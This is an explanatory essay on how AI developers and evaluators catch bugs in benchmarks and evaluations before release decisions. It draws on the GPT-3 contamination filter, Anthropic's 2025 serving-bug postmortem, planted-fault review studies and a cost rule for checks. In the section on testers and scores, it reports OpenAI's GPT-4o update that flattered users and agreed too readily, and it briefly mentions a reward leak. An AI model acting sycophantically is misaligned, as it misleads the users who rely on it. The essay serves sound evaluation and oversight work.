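Models cannot yet take over the design work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The longer a benchmark takes to design, the less useful it is when it is ready. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so those horizons would roughly triple in the six months it might take to build and check a suite.

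### The time available before a release

Outside evaluators often have too little time for the slower checks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. An evaluator with so little time has to audit its tasks before access begins, and can then use the ten days to run them and read transcripts.

Asking the developer questions is another quick check. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An evaluator can use a checklist to learn facts that only the developer knows, such as a difference between the tested model and the one about to be released, but not to find a bug that neither has noticed.

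### What a late discovery costs

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it tried to remove from the training data any text that overlapped with the benchmarks it would use to test the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that a bug in the filter left some of the overlaps in, and that retraining was too expensive. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, estimated at the time that one training run would cost about $4.6 million.

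The researchers could only estimate the bug's effect on the scores. They made a clean version of each benchmark by removing every question that might have been in the training data, and compared the model's scores on the two versions. Most scores barely changed. They marked a few results as suspect and left out several benchmarks that overlapped too heavily with the training data. A known-answer test might have caught the bug before training. An engineer could have put some benchmark questions into a few ordinary documents, run the filter, and checked that it removed them all.

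A bug in a running service is cheaper to fix, but users suffer until someone finds it. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic.
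- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that hardly ever fit, so that an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the code that selects each token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The program then sometimes dropped the most probable token.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, tried the models by hand and released changes to a small group first. It says its evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

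The first bug's small size helps explain why a benchmark would miss it. Even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer, an error rate of 0.8% could lower a score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the random variation between runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic acknowledged it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones that better distinguish working code from broken code, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. An evaluation on a separate test server could never have exposed the routing error. Anthropic also planned better tools for investigating user complaints without compromising privacy.

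### When a check is worth its cost

A team can compare the cost of a check, C, with the loss it can expect the check to prevent. The check is worth running if

C < q × d × L,

where q is the chance that there is a bug big enough to affect the decision, d is the chance that the check finds it, and L is the loss avoided by finding it now instead of later. C includes computing, expert time, delay and the time people spend on false alarms.

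q depends on how close the result is to the threshold for the decision. If a dangerous-capability score is 10% and extra safeguards start at 45%, only a very large bug could change the decision. If the score is 43%, a grader that is slightly too strict could change it. L depends on whether the company can reverse the decision. It can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and correcting a training run may mean paying for it again.

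Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A company is about to release a model. It thinks there is a 5% chance that a bug has distorted the main evaluation enough to change the decision, and that finding the bug after release would cost $2 million more than finding it now. A model can read the transcripts for $1,000, and an expert can check its findings in 20 hours for $3,000. The company expects this to catch 60% of such bugs. The check costs $4,000 and its expected benefit is

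0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000,000 = $60,000,

so the company should run it.

Suppose the readers find nothing. The chance of a consequential bug falls to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.6) = 2.1%.

The company now considers an audit of every task, which would cost $215,000 and find 70% of the remaining bugs. Its expected benefit is about $29,000, so it is not worthwhile for this decision alone. It would be worthwhile if discovering a bug late cost more than about $15 million, or if the company expected to use the benchmark for at least eight similar decisions.

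Delay can cost more than the check that causes it. If each day of waiting costs $100,000, a $4,000 check that holds up the release for two days costs $204,000 in total. The same check causes no delay if it runs while other release work continues. Teams should therefore start slow checks early, even when they are not sure they will need the results.

These estimates will be rough, but the decision often does not require precise ones. If L is $2 million, the $4,000 check is worthwhile whenever q × d exceeds 0.2%. The larger problem is that a company may leave harm to other people out of L, and a team eager to release may choose a low q. For safety decisions, it makes sense for someone outside the product team to set L and q before the scores arrive.

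### How many planted mistakes do people find?

The value of d is hard to know because nobody can count the bugs a check missed. Researchers get around this by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers find. Little of this work concerns evaluation code, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of analysis.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), students looked for errors planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If three people each found 63% independently, together they would find 95%. The shortfall suggests that reviewers tend to miss the same errors, just as separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes.

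Fewer than one in ten of Ferman and Finamor's applicants noticed the error in their data, a far lower rate than among Panko's students. The percentages are not directly comparable because the two studies used different people and errors. But Panko's students knew their job was to find errors, while the applicants were trying to produce a result. A reviewer who only looks for bugs will probably find more of them than a colleague who reads the code while using it.

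Models can do some of this reviewing. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Models caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. Models also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a model did so less often than the model alone. Most of the programs were much smaller than an evaluation harness, where a fault may depend on how several programs interact.

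A team can measure d for its own reviewers by planting, say, ten faults in a copy of its evaluation code. The faults should be based on real cases, such as a ">" in place of ">=", a total divided by the wrong number, or a grader that receives the model's reasoning. The reviewers should not know how many there are. If they find six, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from 26% to 88%, so one exercise gives only a rough estimate. It also shows which kinds of fault the reviewers miss, which may be more useful.

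### Which checks should block a decision

Cheap checks should come first, because they can save the cost of later ones. For example, a team should fix a grader that rejects its own reference solutions before paying engineers to audit tasks.

| Typical time | Check | What should wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | First loss, one small batch, test cases for the grader, a reference solution and an empty answer | The training run or evaluation |
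| Hours | Reading what the grader receives, and a sample of passes and failures | Any use of the score outside the team |
| Days | Repeated runs, a model reading every transcript, a second implementation or harness | Decisions where the score is close to a threshold or is the main evidence |
| Weeks or more | Expert review of every task, new tasks with human trials | Decisions that are hard to reverse and rely heavily on the benchmark |

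The times are approximate and depend on the size of the evaluation. Redwood Research guessed that it would take a few person-hours to notice Anthropic's larger reward leak, which would put that check in the second row. A check that takes minutes should run automatically and stop the job if it fails, so that nobody has to argue for a delay.

A team can sometimes act before the slower checks finish. It might release a model to a small group, or apply the safeguards for the higher risk level until the audit is complete. Adding temporary safeguards has drawbacks, but it means the team doesn't have to choose between a long delay and trusting a doubtful score.

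### When testers and scores disagree

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the results from the evaluations and the trial were good. OpenAI chose to release the update rather than hold it back, and later called this the wrong decision. Within days of the release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

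None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the good scores were not evidence that the testers were wrong. The user trial could even have favored a sycophantic model, because people may enjoy flattery. OpenAI also thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the part of the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The measures were poor, but there may have been no bug in how the scores were calculated.

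Under the cost rule, the testers' unease should have raised q, the chance of a serious problem, enough to justify a few days' delay to find out what was bothering them. For instance, staff could have shown both versions of the model a set of bad business plans and counted how often each praised them.

OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good. It also promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

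Testers have vague doubts about many good models, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. A reasonable compromise is to let a tester trigger a short, fixed delay of, say, three days, during which someone turns the concern into a test. A named person who is not responsible for the launch date would then decide whether to release the model, and would record the reason for overruling either the tester or the score. If the concern is about a possible bug in the evaluation, the score should not count in favour of release until someone has investigated.

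Sometimes there is no useful score to compare with people's judgment. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations Anthropic had used to rule out the need for its next level of safeguards, ASL-4. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. They said no, and Anthropic did not give the model the ASL-4 rating. The post notes that outsiders may distrust a developer's survey of its own employees and suggests giving independent auditors access to internal information, though it says such efforts are still at an early stage.
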